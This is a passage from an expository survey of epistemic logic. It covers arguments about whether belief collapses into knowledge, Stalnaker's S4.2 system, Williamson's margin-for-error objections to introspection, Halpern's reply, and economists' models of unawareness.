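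Sources credit these results to different people. Joseph Halpern's *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* (1996) traces the argument to Lenzen's 1978 survey of epistemic logic and says that Levesque, and later Lamarre and Shoham, revived it in the 1990s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the equivalence of knowledge and belief to Kraus and Lehmann (1986), and BKp → Kp to Voorbraak (1993). The two accounts are compatible if Lenzen had the argument first, Kraus and Lehmann later stated the equivalence as a theorem, and Voorbraak isolated the part that does not need Bp → BKp.

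### What each premise contributes

Wiebe van der Hoek showed in 1993 that no three of the four premises suffice for the full collapse, so giving up any one of them prevents it. Dana's good world and the bad one, in which a thief has taken her car, are enough to illustrate this. Each row below describes a model in which one premise fails and the other three hold. In the bad world of every model, Dana believes that the car is where she left it but does not know it.

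| Premise that fails | Accessible for knowledge | Compatible with her beliefs | Dana in the bad world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom 5 | from good: good; from bad: both | good, in either world | believes that she knows where the car is |
| Beliefs are consistent | both, from either world | no world at all | believes everything, including contradictions |
| Knowledge implies belief | from good: good; from bad: bad | good, in either world | knows that the car is gone but believes that it is there |
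| Bp → BKp | both, from either world | good, in either world | believes that the car is there, and also believes that she does not know it |

Halpern lists three ways out, and allowing inconsistent beliefs is not among them. The other rows all have defenders.

### Believing something without believing that one knows it

Kraus and Lehmann, Moses and Shoham, and Friedman and Halpern all gave up Bp → BKp. Halpern is most sympathetic to this approach because it makes situations relatively easy to model. The modeller specifies a set of worlds consistent with the agent's information, and within it a smaller set to which the agent gives probability 1. The agent knows what is true throughout the larger set and believes what is true throughout the smaller one. Moses and Shoham describe belief as knowledge that something follows from an assumption. Dana, for example, might know that her car is there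 if nobody has stolen it, and might assume that nobody has.

False beliefs are possible in these models, but BKp → Kp still holds, since its proof does not use the discarded premise. If a colleague asks this Dana whether she knows where her car is, she has to answer that she is only assuming it. Most people do not talk that way about their cars, though a careful engineer might about a component she has not tested.

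The approach also has a sceptical consequence. Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009), in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*, study the logic with S5 for knowledge, KD45 for belief, Kp → Bp and Bp → KBp (whoever believes something knows that she believes it). They prove that in a possible-worlds model of this logic, the belief relation completely determines the knowledge relation. One world is accessible from another exactly when the agent has the same beliefs in both:

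- If v is accessible from w, her beliefs must be the same in v as in w, because in w she knows what she believes and what she does not.
- If her beliefs are the same in w and v, some world z is compatible with her beliefs in both. Knowledge implies belief, so z is accessible from both w and v. By symmetry and transitivity, v is accessible from w.

An agent in such a model therefore knows p only if p is true in every world where she has exactly her present beliefs. Dana's beliefs are the same whether or not her car has been stolen, so she does not know where it is even when it hasn't been.

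### Knowing something without believing it

Most philosophers accept that knowledge implies belief, but some have disputed this. Colin Radford described a man, Jean, who takes a quiz on English history and thinks he is only guessing. Jean gets many answers right because he learned them years ago, though he has forgotten doing so. Radford concluded that Jean knows the answers without believing them. According to *Knowing That P Without Believing that P*, a large majority of epistemologists side with Radford's opponent David Armstrong. The paper suggests that people without philosophical training may be more likely to share Radford's view.

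Baumann (2019), in *Knowledge Requires Belief*, argues that whether knowledge requires belief depends on what "belief" means, because the belief required for knowledge can involve a different degree of conviction from belief in general. The proof of the full collapse, however, needs a single notion of belief throughout. If B means conviction, Bp → BKp is plausible, but Jean is a possible counterexample to Kp → Bp, since he is not convinced of his answers. If B means something weaker, Kp → Bp is safer, but Bp → BKp is false. A defender of S5 can therefore reasonably doubt that the three premises are ever true together. Jean's case does not help her block the proof of BKp → Kp, though, because weak belief is enough for that proof.

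Voorbraak proposed logics that keep both S5 and Bp → BKp but drop the general principle that knowledge implies belief. Halpern explains that Voorbraak kept this principle for statements about the agent's own beliefs and dropped it for ordinary facts. An agent could then know that her car is gone while firmly believing that it is on the street. This makes sense if "know" refers to information somehow available to her, but that differs greatly from the ordinary use of the word.

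Halpern's own proposal gives up less. He restricts "knowledge implies belief" to objective statements, which contain neither K nor B. This blocks the collapse proofs, which apply the principle to ¬Kp, a statement about the agent's own knowledge. Halpern points out that Lenzen's arguments for the principle concern only objective statements, and argues that it is much less clear what would justify believing that one does not know something. He shows that S5, KD45 and Bp → BKp can hold together without collapse under this restriction.

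His model again has a set of worlds consistent with the agent's information and a smaller set to which she gives probability 1. The new rule is that everything inside the scope of B, including any K, is evaluated as if the smaller set were the only one. For Dana the larger set contains both worlds and the smaller set contains only the good one. Let p be the proposition that the car is where she left it. In the bad world:

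- Bp is true, because p is true in the good world.
- Kp is false, because p is false in the bad world, which is in the larger set.
- K¬Kp is true, because Kp is false in both worlds.
- BKp is true, because p is true throughout the smaller set.

Dana knows that she does not know where her car is, but believes that she does. The proofs fail at the step from K¬Kp to B¬Kp, which assumes that knowing something implies believing it.

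The drawback is that K¬Kp no longer describes anything Dana could recognise in herself. She "knows" something that she would sincerely deny and that plays no part in what she does. K still has a clear meaning in this logic, since an observer can use it to describe what Dana's information rules out, but philosophers reject axiom 5 for a different kind of knowledge. Halpern would not insist that the two kinds are the same, since he thinks that "knowledge" has several legitimate interpretations and that the right one depends on the application.

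### Stalnaker's system

Lenzen, and later Lamarre and Shoham, gave up axiom 5 instead. Robert Stalnaker followed the same course in the system he set out in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2006). He treats belief as subjective certainty, and knowledge obeys S4, so it is factive and positively introspective. Five further axioms govern belief:

| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| Bp → ¬B¬p | Beliefs are consistent. |
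| Kp → Bp | Knowledge implies belief. |
| Bp → KBp | Whoever believes p knows that she believes it. |
| ¬Bp → K¬Bp | Whoever does not believe p knows that she does not believe it. |
| Bp → BKp | Whoever believes p believes that she knows it. |

The central theorem is that Bp is equivalent to ¬K¬Kp. A person believes p exactly when, for all she knows, she knows p. From left to right:

1. Bp (supposition)
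2. BKp (the last axiom)
3. ¬B¬Kp (consistency)
4. ¬K¬Kp (if she knew ¬Kp, she would believe it)

From right to left:

1. ¬K¬Kp (supposition)
2. ¬K¬Bp (if she knew that she did not believe p, she could infer that she did not know p, contrary to line 1)
3. Bp (the fourth axiom, contraposed)

Given this equivalence, the contrapositive of axiom 5, ¬K¬Kp → Kp, becomes Bp → Kp, so adding axiom 5 would fully collapse belief into knowledge. The symmetry axiom, in its equivalent form ¬K¬Kp → p, becomes Bp → p, so it excludes false belief.

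Negating both sides of the equivalence shows that K¬Kp is equivalent to ¬Bp. People know that they do not know something exactly when they do not believe it. In Stalnaker's system, negative introspection therefore fails only when someone is convinced of something without knowing it. It holds for every question on which a person has no settled opinion. For example, Zoe has no opinion about whether there is a dog in the yard, and she knows that she does not know.

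The resulting logic of belief is exactly KD45. Consistency is an axiom, and the introspection principles for belief follow immediately because a person believes whatever she knows about her beliefs. It is harder to show that someone who believes p and believes q also believes their conjunction.

1. Suppose that Bp and Bq are true in w. Then BKq is too, so by the equivalence KKq is true in some world v accessible from w.
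2. In w she knows that she believes p, so Bp is true in v. By the equivalence, Kp is true in some world u accessible from v.
3. Since KKq is true in v, Kq is true in u. So in u she knows both p and q, and therefore their conjunction.
4. By the equivalence, she believes the conjunction in v. So in w she does not know that she does not believe it, and by the fourth axiom she does believe it.

Knowledge obeys S4.2, a logic slightly stronger than S4. Replacing each B in the consistency axiom with its equivalent gives ¬K¬Kp → K¬K¬p, the axiom that turns S4 into S4.2. Conversely, S4.2 and the equivalence together yield all five axioms in the table, so Stalnaker could equally have started from knowledge and defined Bp as ¬K¬Kp.

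Dana's case gives a two-world model of the whole system.

| World | Is p true? | Accessible for knowledge | Compatible with her beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | yes | good | good |
| Bad | no | good, bad | good |

Accessibility for knowledge is the same as in the earlier model of Dana's case, so in the bad world she does not know p and does not know that she does not know it. But she still believes p, because p is true in the good world, which is the only world compatible with her beliefs. The axioms for belief also hold. Her beliefs are the same in both worlds, so she always knows what they are. The good world is accessible from both worlds, so she believes whatever she knows. And in the good world she knows everything that is true there, so whatever she believes, she believes that she knows.

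### The logics between S4 and S5

S4.2 is the weakest of several logics between S4 and S5 that logicians have proposed for knowledge. In the table below, each logic contains all the theorems of those above it.

| Logic | What it adds to S4 | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| S4.2 | ¬K¬Kp → K¬K¬p: any two worlds accessible from w both have access to some third world, which may be one of the two | Lenzen (1978), Stalnaker (2006) |
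| S4.3 | Of any two worlds accessible from w, at least one is accessible from the other | van der Hoek (1993) |
| S4.4 | p → (¬Kp → K¬Kp): whoever does not know a truth knows that she does not know it | von Kutschera (1976) |

S4.4 applies axiom 5 only to true propositions, and S5 extends it to false ones. Logicians already knew these systems as logics of necessity and time. Lenzen (1979) mentions that S4.4 has been described as the "logic of the end of the world", but he found such interpretations hardly satisfying.

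S4.4 is the logic of true belief. Halpern and colleagues prove that if belief obeys KD45 and "the agent knows p" is defined as "p is true and the agent believes p", the theorems about knowledge are exactly those of S4.4. Lenzen had already shown that all the theorems of S4.4 hold under these assumptions. The S4.4 axiom holds because an agent who does not know a truth, in this sense, does not believe it, and by KD45 she is aware that she does not believe it.

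But true belief is not enough for knowledge. When the thieves who stole the other cars on Dana's street ran out of time before taking hers, she was right that it was there but arguably did not know it. She also believed that she knew it, so she was unaware of her ignorance, contrary to S4.4. Klein, Roy and Gratzl use a three-world model to show that Stalnaker's system can distinguish knowledge from true belief, and a similar model fits this case. From the ordinary world, only that world is accessible, while from the near-miss world and the theft world, all three are. In all three worlds Dana believes that the car is there, but she knows it only in the ordinary one.

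This model satisfies S4.3 as well as S4.2, but a person who is wrong about two unrelated things poses a problem for S4.3. Suppose that, without Dana's knowledge, a thief has taken her car and someone has moved her three o'clock meeting. For all she knows, only the car is gone, and for all she knows, only the meeting has moved. In a world where only the car is gone, she knows when the meeting is, so the world where only the meeting has moved is not accessible from there. By the same reasoning, the world where only the car is gone is not accessible from the one where only the meeting has moved. S4.3 requires at least one of these worlds to be accessible from the other. S4.2 requires only that some world be accessible from both, such as the one where neither thing has happened.

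Halpern, Samet and Segev raise an objection that also applies to S4.2. Every theorem of S4.4, and so of every weaker logic in the table, is true of mere true belief. They infer that none of these logics captures what distinguishes knowledge from true belief, whereas S5 knowledge cannot be reduced to belief in this way. They are right that the weaker axioms leave something out, but that does not make the axioms false. Factivity, for example, is true of knowledge even though it is also true of true belief. S5 extends S4.4 with negative introspection for falsehoods, and Dana's stolen car is a counterexample to that principle.

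In another criticism, *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) argues that the principles from which Stalnaker derives S4.2 seem plausible only because "knowledge" shifts between two meanings, one based on evidence a person already has and the other on evidence she could obtain. Under one of these principles, Bp → BKp, anyone who believes p also believes that she knows p. But someone sure that a shop is open may believe that a phone call would confirm it without believing that she already has conclusive evidence. The paper therefore uses separate operators for knowledge and knowability, and defines belief in terms of both.

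### Whether people know their own beliefs

Stalnaker's system rejects negative introspection for knowledge but assumes it for belief. The usual defence is that people have direct access to their own beliefs. Hintikka did not accept negative introspection even for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia places his views closest to S4 for knowledge and KD4 for belief, neither of which includes it. He accepted positive introspection for belief, but Lenzen objected to this.

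*Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* argues that people are often unsure of their own beliefs. Most could not say at what odds they would bet on a candidate to win an election. Its author is unsure whether his preferences give probability 1, or only a very high probability, to the claim that there was a banking crisis in 2008. If the probability is below 1, he is not certain of the crisis but is not certain that he lacks certainty, so negative introspection fails. If it is 1, he is certain of the crisis but not certain that he is, so positive introspection fails.

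Such uncertainty need not be irrational. Finding out one's own degrees of belief means imagining many bets in detail, which may take more effort than the answer is worth. People can even satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference and still be uncertain of their beliefs. The economist Stephen Morris found further axioms that rule out this uncertainty, but concluded that they were not convincing as requirements of rationality.

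These examples weaken Stalnaker's system without helping S5, since neither collapse proof assumes that people know what they believe. In Stalnaker's system, the assumption ¬Bp → K¬Bp is needed for only one half of the central equivalence. Without it, a believer still cannot know that she does not know p, but someone who does not believe p might also fail to know that she does not know it.

### Giving up positive introspection for knowledge

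Stalnaker accepted positive introspection for knowledge only provisionally, so Klein, Roy and Gratzl asked what happens to belief without it. If the five axioms for belief stay in place, belief still obeys KD45, and adding axiom 5 for knowledge would still turn every belief into knowledge. Neither the proof that Bp is equivalent to ¬K¬Kp nor the argument about conjunctions above uses Kp → KKp.

The result is very different if belief is simply *defined* as ¬K¬Kp, and knowledge keeps only closure under known implication, factivity and the axiom ¬K¬Kp → K¬K¬p. With positive introspection this definition gave Stalnaker's system. Without it, a person can believe p and believe q without believing their conjunction, as a model with four worlds shows:

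| World | p | q | Accessible worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | true | true | w₁, w₂, w₃ |
| w₂ | true | false | w₂, w₄ |
| w₃ | false | true | w₃, w₄ |
| w₄ | true | true | w₄ |

In w₂ the agent knows p, and in w₃ she knows q. Both worlds are accessible from w₁, so in w₁ she believes p and believes q. She knows the conjunction only in w₄, which is not accessible from w₁, so in w₁ she does not believe it.

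Both introspection principles for belief fail in this weaker logic too, but some self-knowledge remains. An agent cannot believe "p, but I do not believe p". To believe it, she would need an accessible world in which she knows it. In that world she would know p, and so believe p, but by factivity she would also not believe p. Klein, Roy and Gratzl prove that a complete axiomatisation of belief in this logic requires an infinite series of increasingly demanding conditions of this kind.

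They also show that someone can believe a claim in this sense without giving it a high probability. Suppose that a company will hire two of ten candidates. The logic allows someone to believe of each candidate that she will be hired, because any two of these beliefs can be true together. But that person must give at least one candidate a chance of 20% or less. Someone who rejects positive introspection for knowledge can still adopt Stalnaker's account of belief, but has to assume his axioms linking belief to knowledge, because the definition alone no longer implies them.

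## Inexact perception

Dana's case counts against the symmetry of accessibility. S5 also requires accessibility to be transitive, and ordinary eyesight seems to violate this even when nothing has gone wrong. In a long row of rods, each very slightly longer than the one before, a person cannot tell any rod from its neighbours by length, but she easily sees that the last rod is longer than the first. Being unable to tell lengths apart is therefore reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. If it were transitive, she could not tell the first rod from the last, because she cannot tell any rod from the next.

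This pattern fits Williamson's view that telling two rods apart means knowing that their lengths differ. For all the viewer knows, rods A and B are equal, and for all she knows, B and C are equal. But the possibility in which A equals B may not be the one in which B equals C, and she may know enough to rule out every possibility in which A and C are equal.

### A tree seen from a distance

Accessibility relates worlds, not rods, so the objection needs a case in which the worlds form such a series. In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson describes Mr Magoo, who looks at a distant tree and wonders how tall it is. Suppose he can judge its height only to within one inch, and let each world be a height in whole inches.

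| Height of the tree | Heights accessible to Magoo |
|---|---|
| 98 | 97, 98, 99 |
| 99 | 98, 99, 100 |
| 100 | 99, 100, 101 |
| 101 | 100, 101, 102 |

Let the tree be 100 inches tall. Positive introspection fails:

- Magoo knows that the tree is not 102 inches tall, because 102 is not accessible from 100.
- If the tree were 101 inches tall, he would not know this, because 102 is accessible from 101.
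- Since 101 is accessible from 100, he does not know that he knows it.

Negative introspection fails too:

- Magoo does not know that the tree is not 101 inches tall, because 101 is accessible from 100.
- If the tree were 99 inches tall, he would know this, because 101 is not accessible from 99.
- Since 99 is accessible from 100, he does not know that he lacks this knowledge.

The symmetry axiom holds here, since if one height is within an inch of another, the second is also within an inch of the first. When accessibility is symmetric, it is transitive exactly when it is Euclidean, so axioms 4 and 5 either both hold or both fail. In Magoo's case, both fail because accessibility is not transitive. In Dana's case, axiom 4 holds, but axiom 5 fails because accessibility is not symmetric.

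Nobody has deceived Magoo, and he need not have any false beliefs. He may have no opinion about whether the tree is 101 inches tall. In Stalnaker's system, which includes positive introspection, axiom 5 fails only for people who are convinced of something they do not know. If the tree model is right, axiom 5 also fails for cautious people who are convinced only of what they know.

If Magoo satisfied axiom 5 and knew exactly how good his eyesight is, he could work out the tree's exact height just by reflecting on what he cannot see. When the tree is 100 inches tall, he cannot rule out 101, and by axiom 5 he knows that he cannot. But he also knows that he could rule out 101 if the tree were 99 inches tall, so he can conclude that it is not 99. In the same way, he can conclude from his inability to rule out 99 that the tree is not 101. Crescenzi recommended this kind of reasoning to Bob, who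 had two states to choose between, but it would give Magoo more precise knowledge than his eyes can supply.

A person can fail to know something even when her evidence makes it almost certain that she knows it. Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, uses three worlds in a row, x, y and z, each accessible from itself and its neighbours. Let p be true in x and y only. A person then knows p in x but not in y. By adding copies of y, Williamson shows that someone can know p although her evidence makes it almost certain that she does not. Now suppose instead that there are 98 copies of x, one y and one z, all equally likely. A person in y cannot rule out any of them, so she does not know p, but the probability on her evidence that she knows p is 98%.

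### The margin-for-error argument

A defender of S5 can object that the table simply assumes an intransitive relation. Williamson's main argument starts instead from premises about what Magoo knows. Dutant, in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*, sets it out for a tree 100 inches tall, with five premises:

- Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
- For every number i, Magoo knows that he cannot rule out a height of i inches if the tree is really one inch taller than that.
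- Knowledge obeys closure under known implication.
- Knowledge is factive.
- Whatever Magoo knows about the tree's height, he knows that he knows.

These lead to a contradiction:

1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall (first premise).
2. He knows that he knows this (positive introspection).
3. He knows that if he knows the tree is not 0 inches tall, it is not 1 inch tall (the margin premise, contraposed).
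4. He knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall (lines 2 and 3, by closure).
5. After 99 more rounds of the same reasoning, he knows that the tree is not 100 inches tall.
6. The tree is not 100 inches tall (factivity). But it is.

Williamson gives up positive introspection. Since factivity and axiom 5 together entail positive introspection, axiom 5 has to go as well.

The margin premise rests on the idea that knowledge must be safe from error. Suppose that the tree is 100 inches tall and Magoo judges, correctly, that it is not 99. With eyesight like his, he could easily have made the same judgement about a tree 99 inches tall, so he was lucky to be right. The argument resembles the sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains from a heap one at a time. Dutant notes that the step from one heap to the next is tempting because "heap" is vague, whereas the margin premise depends on the limits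 of Magoo's eyesight and would remain plausible even if "know" had a perfectly sharp meaning. The exact size of Magoo's margin doesn't matter, as long as it is always well over a tenth of an inch and he knows it is at least a tenth.

### Why philosophers defend positive introspection

Stalnaker, Daniel Greco, Nilanjan Das and Bernhard Salow, and Kevin Dorst have defended positive introspection in recent years. One of the main arguments for it is that, if people should assert only what they know, it explains why it is odd to say "I have hands, but I don't know that I know I have hands". To know the whole sentence, the speaker would have to know that she has hands. By positive introspection, she would then know that she knows it, so the second half would be false.

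This argument does not carry over to axiom 5. The matching sentence is "I don't know that p, and I don't know that I don't know it". Nobody can know this, but factivity alone explains why. Anyone who knew the first half would know that she did not know p, which would make the second half false. So the oddity of the sentence does not support negative introspection.

Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, argue against positive introspection without using margins for error. Their character Dudley says that he knows he has hands, but that he does not have a hundred layers of knowledge that he has hands (knowing that he knows that he knows, and so on). He says only what he believes, and he never believes something he knows to be false. So he does not know that he has the hundred layers. But if positive introspection holds and he knows he has hands, then he does know that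 he has the hundred layers.

A defender might answer that Dudley has one set of beliefs in the philosophy classroom and another in everyday life, and that each set satisfies positive introspection. Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that people deny the principle in the classroom while pointing at their hands. If their classroom beliefs satisfied it, they could know nothing there about their hands or anything else around them. A defender can also treat the principle as a useful idealisation with exceptions, but then it cannot be used to model people who reject it.

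Dudley's case resembles the argument that axiom 5 rules out mistaken beliefs about one's own knowledge. Both depend on the assumption that people do not believe what they know to be false. The argument against axiom 5 is stronger because it requires only an ordinary mistake like Dana's, not unusual opinions about knowledge.

### Rejecting the margin premise

Sharon and Spectre argue in *Mr. Magoo's Mistake* (2008) that the margin premise is true only of what Magoo knows just by looking. If he had measured the tree and found it was 101 inches tall, he would know that it was not 100. In the derivation, he learns by looking that the tree is not 0 inches tall, but he learns by inference that it is not 1 inch tall. The restricted premise does not apply to this inferred knowledge, so the reasoning stops after one round.

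In *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, Dokic and Égré (2009) separate perceptual from non-perceptual knowledge. In *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, Cohen (2023) holds that margins for error describe what a person learns from one inexact observation, not everything she knows.

But even one round may be too many. When the tree is 100 inches tall, Magoo knows just by looking that it is neither 98 nor 102 inches. If he also knows that his margin for error is a full inch, one round lets him rule out 99 and 101 as well, so he knows the exact height. A defender can answer that real observers know only that their margin exceeds some much smaller amount, so reflection adds little to what they see. This answer makes the reply more plausible as a defence of axiom 4, but it doesn't support axiom 5, because Dana's ignorance does not come from a margin for error.

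Other critics reject the idea that knowledge must be safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* describes a case from Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh. A man drinks pure water beside a woman who has just won the lottery. If she had lost, she would have slipped an undetectable toxin into his glass. He seems to know that his water is pure, although he could easily have been wrong.

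Dutant is not persuaded that such cases help, because Williamson needs only a limited principle about judging heights by eye, and anyone who denies it for Magoo must allow that he could know a tree was not 100 inches tall when it was 99. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects more specifically that the argument for margins fails when the quantity in question has the same value in all similar cases. If the tree could not easily have been any other height, there is no danger that a small change in the tree would have made a true judgement about its height false. These objections remove a reason for rejecting the two introspection principles, but give no reason to accept axiom 5.

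### Normal conditions

Greco and Stalnaker base their defence on the information that a person's state carries. Her state carries the information that p if, in normal conditions, she is in that state only when p is true. She knows p, or is at least in a position to know it, when conditions are normal and her state carries this information. Williamson, in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, restates this in terms of accessibility between worlds. World v is accessible from w when she is in the same state in both and, if w is normal, v is normal too.

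This relation is transitive, so positive introspection holds in all worlds. It need not be symmetric, because a normal world can be accessible from an abnormal one but never the other way round. If the good world in Dana's case is normal and the bad one is not, the result is the same as the earlier model of her stolen car. Among normal worlds, though, accessibility is sameness of state, which is an equivalence relation. This defence therefore preserves axiom 4 in all worlds and axiom 5 in normal ones, much as Salow's suggestion about abnormal possibilities did for Lewis's theory.

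Williamson doubts the assumption, used in the proof of positive introspection, that whatever is normal is normally normal. When it had only just become normal for women to vote, for example, it was not yet normal for this to be normal. He also objects that, on the normality account, a person can never rule out being in a normal world, so she can never know that she violates axiom 5. Yet a reliable witness could tell her that she does, without saying which proposition is involved.

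### Halpern's estimates and reports

Halpern's (2018) reply, in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, would preserve both principles. He imagines a robot that tastes coffee with a sensor. The sensor's reading goes up by one for every ten grains of sugar, but it can be off by up to four grains. The robot reports two cups as equally sweet if their readings differ by at most one, since two tastings of the same cup could differ by that much.

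Cups with 15, 25 and 35 grains always give readings of 1, 2 and 3. The robot reports that the first cup is as sweet as the second and the second as sweet as the third, but not that the first is as sweet as the third. Its reports are intransitive, although having the same reading is an equivalence relation.

Dutant applies this idea to the tree. A world now consists of a height and Magoo's estimate of it, which is never off by more than an inch. Two worlds are accessible from each other when his estimate is the same in both.

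| Magoo's estimate | Heights he cannot rule out | Does he know that the tree is not 101 inches tall? |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 97, 98, 99 | yes |
| 99 | 98, 99, 100 | yes |
| 100 | 99, 100, 101 | no |
| 101 | 100, 101, 102 | no |

His knowledge of the height now depends only on his estimate. If he estimates 100 inches, he cannot rule out 101, and the same is true in every world accessible to him, including the one where the tree is 99 inches tall. So he knows that he cannot rule out 101. Axioms 4 and 5 both hold, even though he does not know the exact height.

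The margin premise is false in this model. When the tree is 100 inches tall and Magoo estimates 99, he knows that it is not 101. Likewise, when the robot gets a reading of 2 from a cup with 16 grains, it can exclude 15, since 15 grains never produce that reading. Dutant replaces the margin premise with the premise that if Magoo *estimates* a height of i + 1 inches, he cannot rule out i. The chain of inferences then cannot start. Oddly, Magoo can learn something from an estimate an inch too low that he would not have learned from an accurate one.

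Halpern can also recover an intransitive relation much like Williamson's. He uses one operator for what an agent reports, which depends on her state, and another for what is definitely so, which depends on the objective facts. Each obeys negative introspection, but the combination "she would definitely report that p" does not. In Magoo's case, the combination means that the tree's height guarantees he will report p, whatever estimate he forms. A height of 98 inches guarantees that he will rule out 101, but a height of 99 does not, because he might then estimate 100. On this analysis, the failures of introspection in the first tree model concern what the height guarantees, while S5 describes what Magoo's state rules out.

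### Whether people can read their own states

Halpern's solution requires Magoo to know exactly what his estimate is. Dutant drops this assumption by having Magoo estimate his own estimate, which he can also get wrong by an inch. Suppose he estimates that the tree is 100 inches tall, and correctly judges that this is his estimate. For all he can tell, his estimate is really 99. He knows that the tree is not 98 inches tall, but he would not know this if his estimate were 99, so he does not know that he knows it, and positive introspection fails. Negative introspection also fails, because he does not know that the tree is not 101 inches tall, but for all he can tell he does, since he would know it if his estimate were 99.

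Williamson uses an unmarked clock with a single hand to argue that this problem is general. Someone looking at the clock can rule out some positions of the hand but cannot tell exactly where it points. She could not detect a small enough turn of the hand if her impression of it changed to match and everything else about her situation stayed the same. A chain of such turns eventually brings the hand to a position that she can rule out, so accessibility is not transitive. The proof does not assume that accessibility is symmetric, and it allows her to have blind spots and biases.

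In Halpern's model the proof fails because the agent detects even the smallest change in her impression. Williamson finds this implausible for people, because their introspection, like their vision, is not perfectly precise. A person's bodily state carries exact information about her blood pressure, but she still needs an instrument to measure it.

Das and Salow try to do without such perfect access. They argue that someone who knows p can use that knowledge as a basis for believing that she knows p, and so come to know that she knows it. Williamson objects that whether a belief counts as knowledge depends on how reliable beliefs with the same basis are, and having the same basis is a transitive relation. In the clock case, a belief about a hand turned by one degree should count in the comparison, but a belief about a hand turned by 180 degrees should not. No transitive relation can do both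 if it treats all positions of the hand alike and counts smaller turns whenever it counts larger ones. Even if Das and Salow can answer this, their method defends only axiom 4. Following the same rule, Dana would go from believing that her car is where she left it to believing that she knows this, and she would be wrong.

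## Things a person has never thought of

A man signs a contract to have a house built and decides where the driveway will go. City regulations forbid a driveway in that spot, but it has never occurred to him that a city might regulate driveways. He does not know that the regulations forbid his driveway, and it would be absurd to say that he knows he does not know it. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini 1998) takes this example from the economist Oliver Hart, who did not foresee the problem when planning his own home.

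Economists call the man's condition unawareness. He does not have the proposition in mind at all, which is different from being unsure whether it is true. Unawareness matters in economics because people cannot write contracts that provide for events they have not foreseen. By the 1990s some economists were using unawareness to criticise their own standard model. Bacharach and Mongin (1994) call negative introspection "highly questionable from the epistemological standpoint" in *Epistemic Logic and the Foundations of Game Theory*, their foreword to a special issue of *Theory and Decision*.

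### The dog that did not bark

In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes draws attention to the curious incident of the dog in the night-time. When told that the dog did nothing, he replies that this was the curious incident. In the version economists use, the dog would have barked at an intruder, so Holmes concludes from its silence that there was none. Dr Watson does not make this inference. Geanakoplos (2021) opens *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, which he first circulated in 1989, with the dialogue and suggests that most economic actors are more like Watson than Holmes.

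The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Example of a Nonpartitional Knowledge function* models the story with two states.

| State | P for Holmes | P for Watson |
|---|---|---|
| ω₁: an intruder came and the dog barked | {ω₁} | {ω₁} |
| ω₂: nobody came and the dog was silent | {ω₂} | {ω₁, ω₂} |

Watson's sets have the same structure as Bob's and Dana's, so axiom 5 fails at ω₂. At ω₂, Watson does not know that an intruder came, but he has not ruled out the state in which he would know it.

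Geanakoplos suggests several other stories with this structure. If a decaying ozone layer emitted gamma rays, scientists would notice the rays and work out the cause. If the layer were intact, they might not notice the absence of rays they had never thought to look for. In another story, a gambler might be unable to face the news that his horse is losing. Rustichini and Modica (1997), in *Awareness and Partitional Informational Structures*, interpret Watson's case as unawareness, meaning that on the silent night it does not occur to him that the dog might bark.

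The two-state model does not fit this interpretation well, because at ω₂ Watson still leaves open ω₁, where the dog barks. One could remove the state he has not thought of from his possibilities. Geanakoplos allows for this by calling a state unimaginable if it belongs to none of the agent's sets P(ω). But in the model, an agent who never leaves a state open "knows" that it does not obtain. The man with the driveway would then be certain that no regulation forbids it, even when one does. Axiom 5 would hold in such a model, but factivity would fail.

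### Defining awareness in terms of knowledge

In 1994 the same two economists proposed a definition of awareness, which Modica and Rustichini (1999) restate in *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures*. A person may be certain whether p is true, or she may be consciously uncertain, which means that she does not know and knows that she does not. Otherwise p is not present to her mind, and she does not know p, does not know that she does not know it, and so on without end. She is aware of p in the first two cases. With Ap for "the agent is aware of p" and ∨ for "or", the definition is:

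> Ap = Kp ∨ K¬Kp

Axiom 5, ¬Kp → K¬Kp, is logically equivalent to Kp ∨ K¬Kp. Under this definition, it therefore means that everyone is aware of everything.

The definition gives odd results when someone is mistaken. After the theft, Dana does not know that her car is where she left it, and she does not know that she does not know this. The definition therefore counts her as unaware of the proposition, even as she tells a colleague that the car is there. Yet it counts her as aware of the negation, because she knows that she does not know that the car is gone.

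Modica and Rustichini exclude such results with a symmetry condition, Ap ↔ A¬p, under which an agent is aware of a proposition exactly when she is aware of its negation. The condition is natural, since anyone who can think of rain can also think of its not raining. Modica and Rustichini proved that adding it to S4 yields S5, even though it looks much weaker than axiom 5. The proof below adapts one in Tada (2024), *AU Introspection and Symmetry under non-trivial unawareness*. In it, Up abbreviates ¬Ap, "the agent is unaware of p".

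1. ¬KUp. If she knew that she was unaware of p, she would know that she did not know p. By factivity she would also be unaware of p, and so would not know this.
2. K¬KUp. Line 1 is a theorem, and in S4 the agent knows every theorem.
3. AUp (line 2, by the definition of awareness).
4. AAp (line 3, by the symmetry condition, since Up is the negation of Ap).
5. KAp ∨ K¬KAp (line 4, by the definition).
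6. The second half of line 5 is impossible. By positive introspection, whoever is aware of p knows that she is. So if she knew ¬KAp, she could infer that she was unaware of p, contrary to line 1.
7. So KAp, and by factivity Ap.

Since p was arbitrary, she is aware of everything, which is axiom 5.

Line 2 is suspicious because it has the agent know a theorem about p even if she has never thought of p. Modica and Rustichini therefore weaken the rules of inference. Under the usual rules, someone who knows p also knows "p or q", and so becomes aware of q by logic alone. In their 1999 system, an agent who knows the premises is guaranteed to know the conclusion only if the premises and conclusion all contain the same basic propositions. She reasons about what she is aware of as well as any S5 agent, and her information again forms a partition of the states she can describe.

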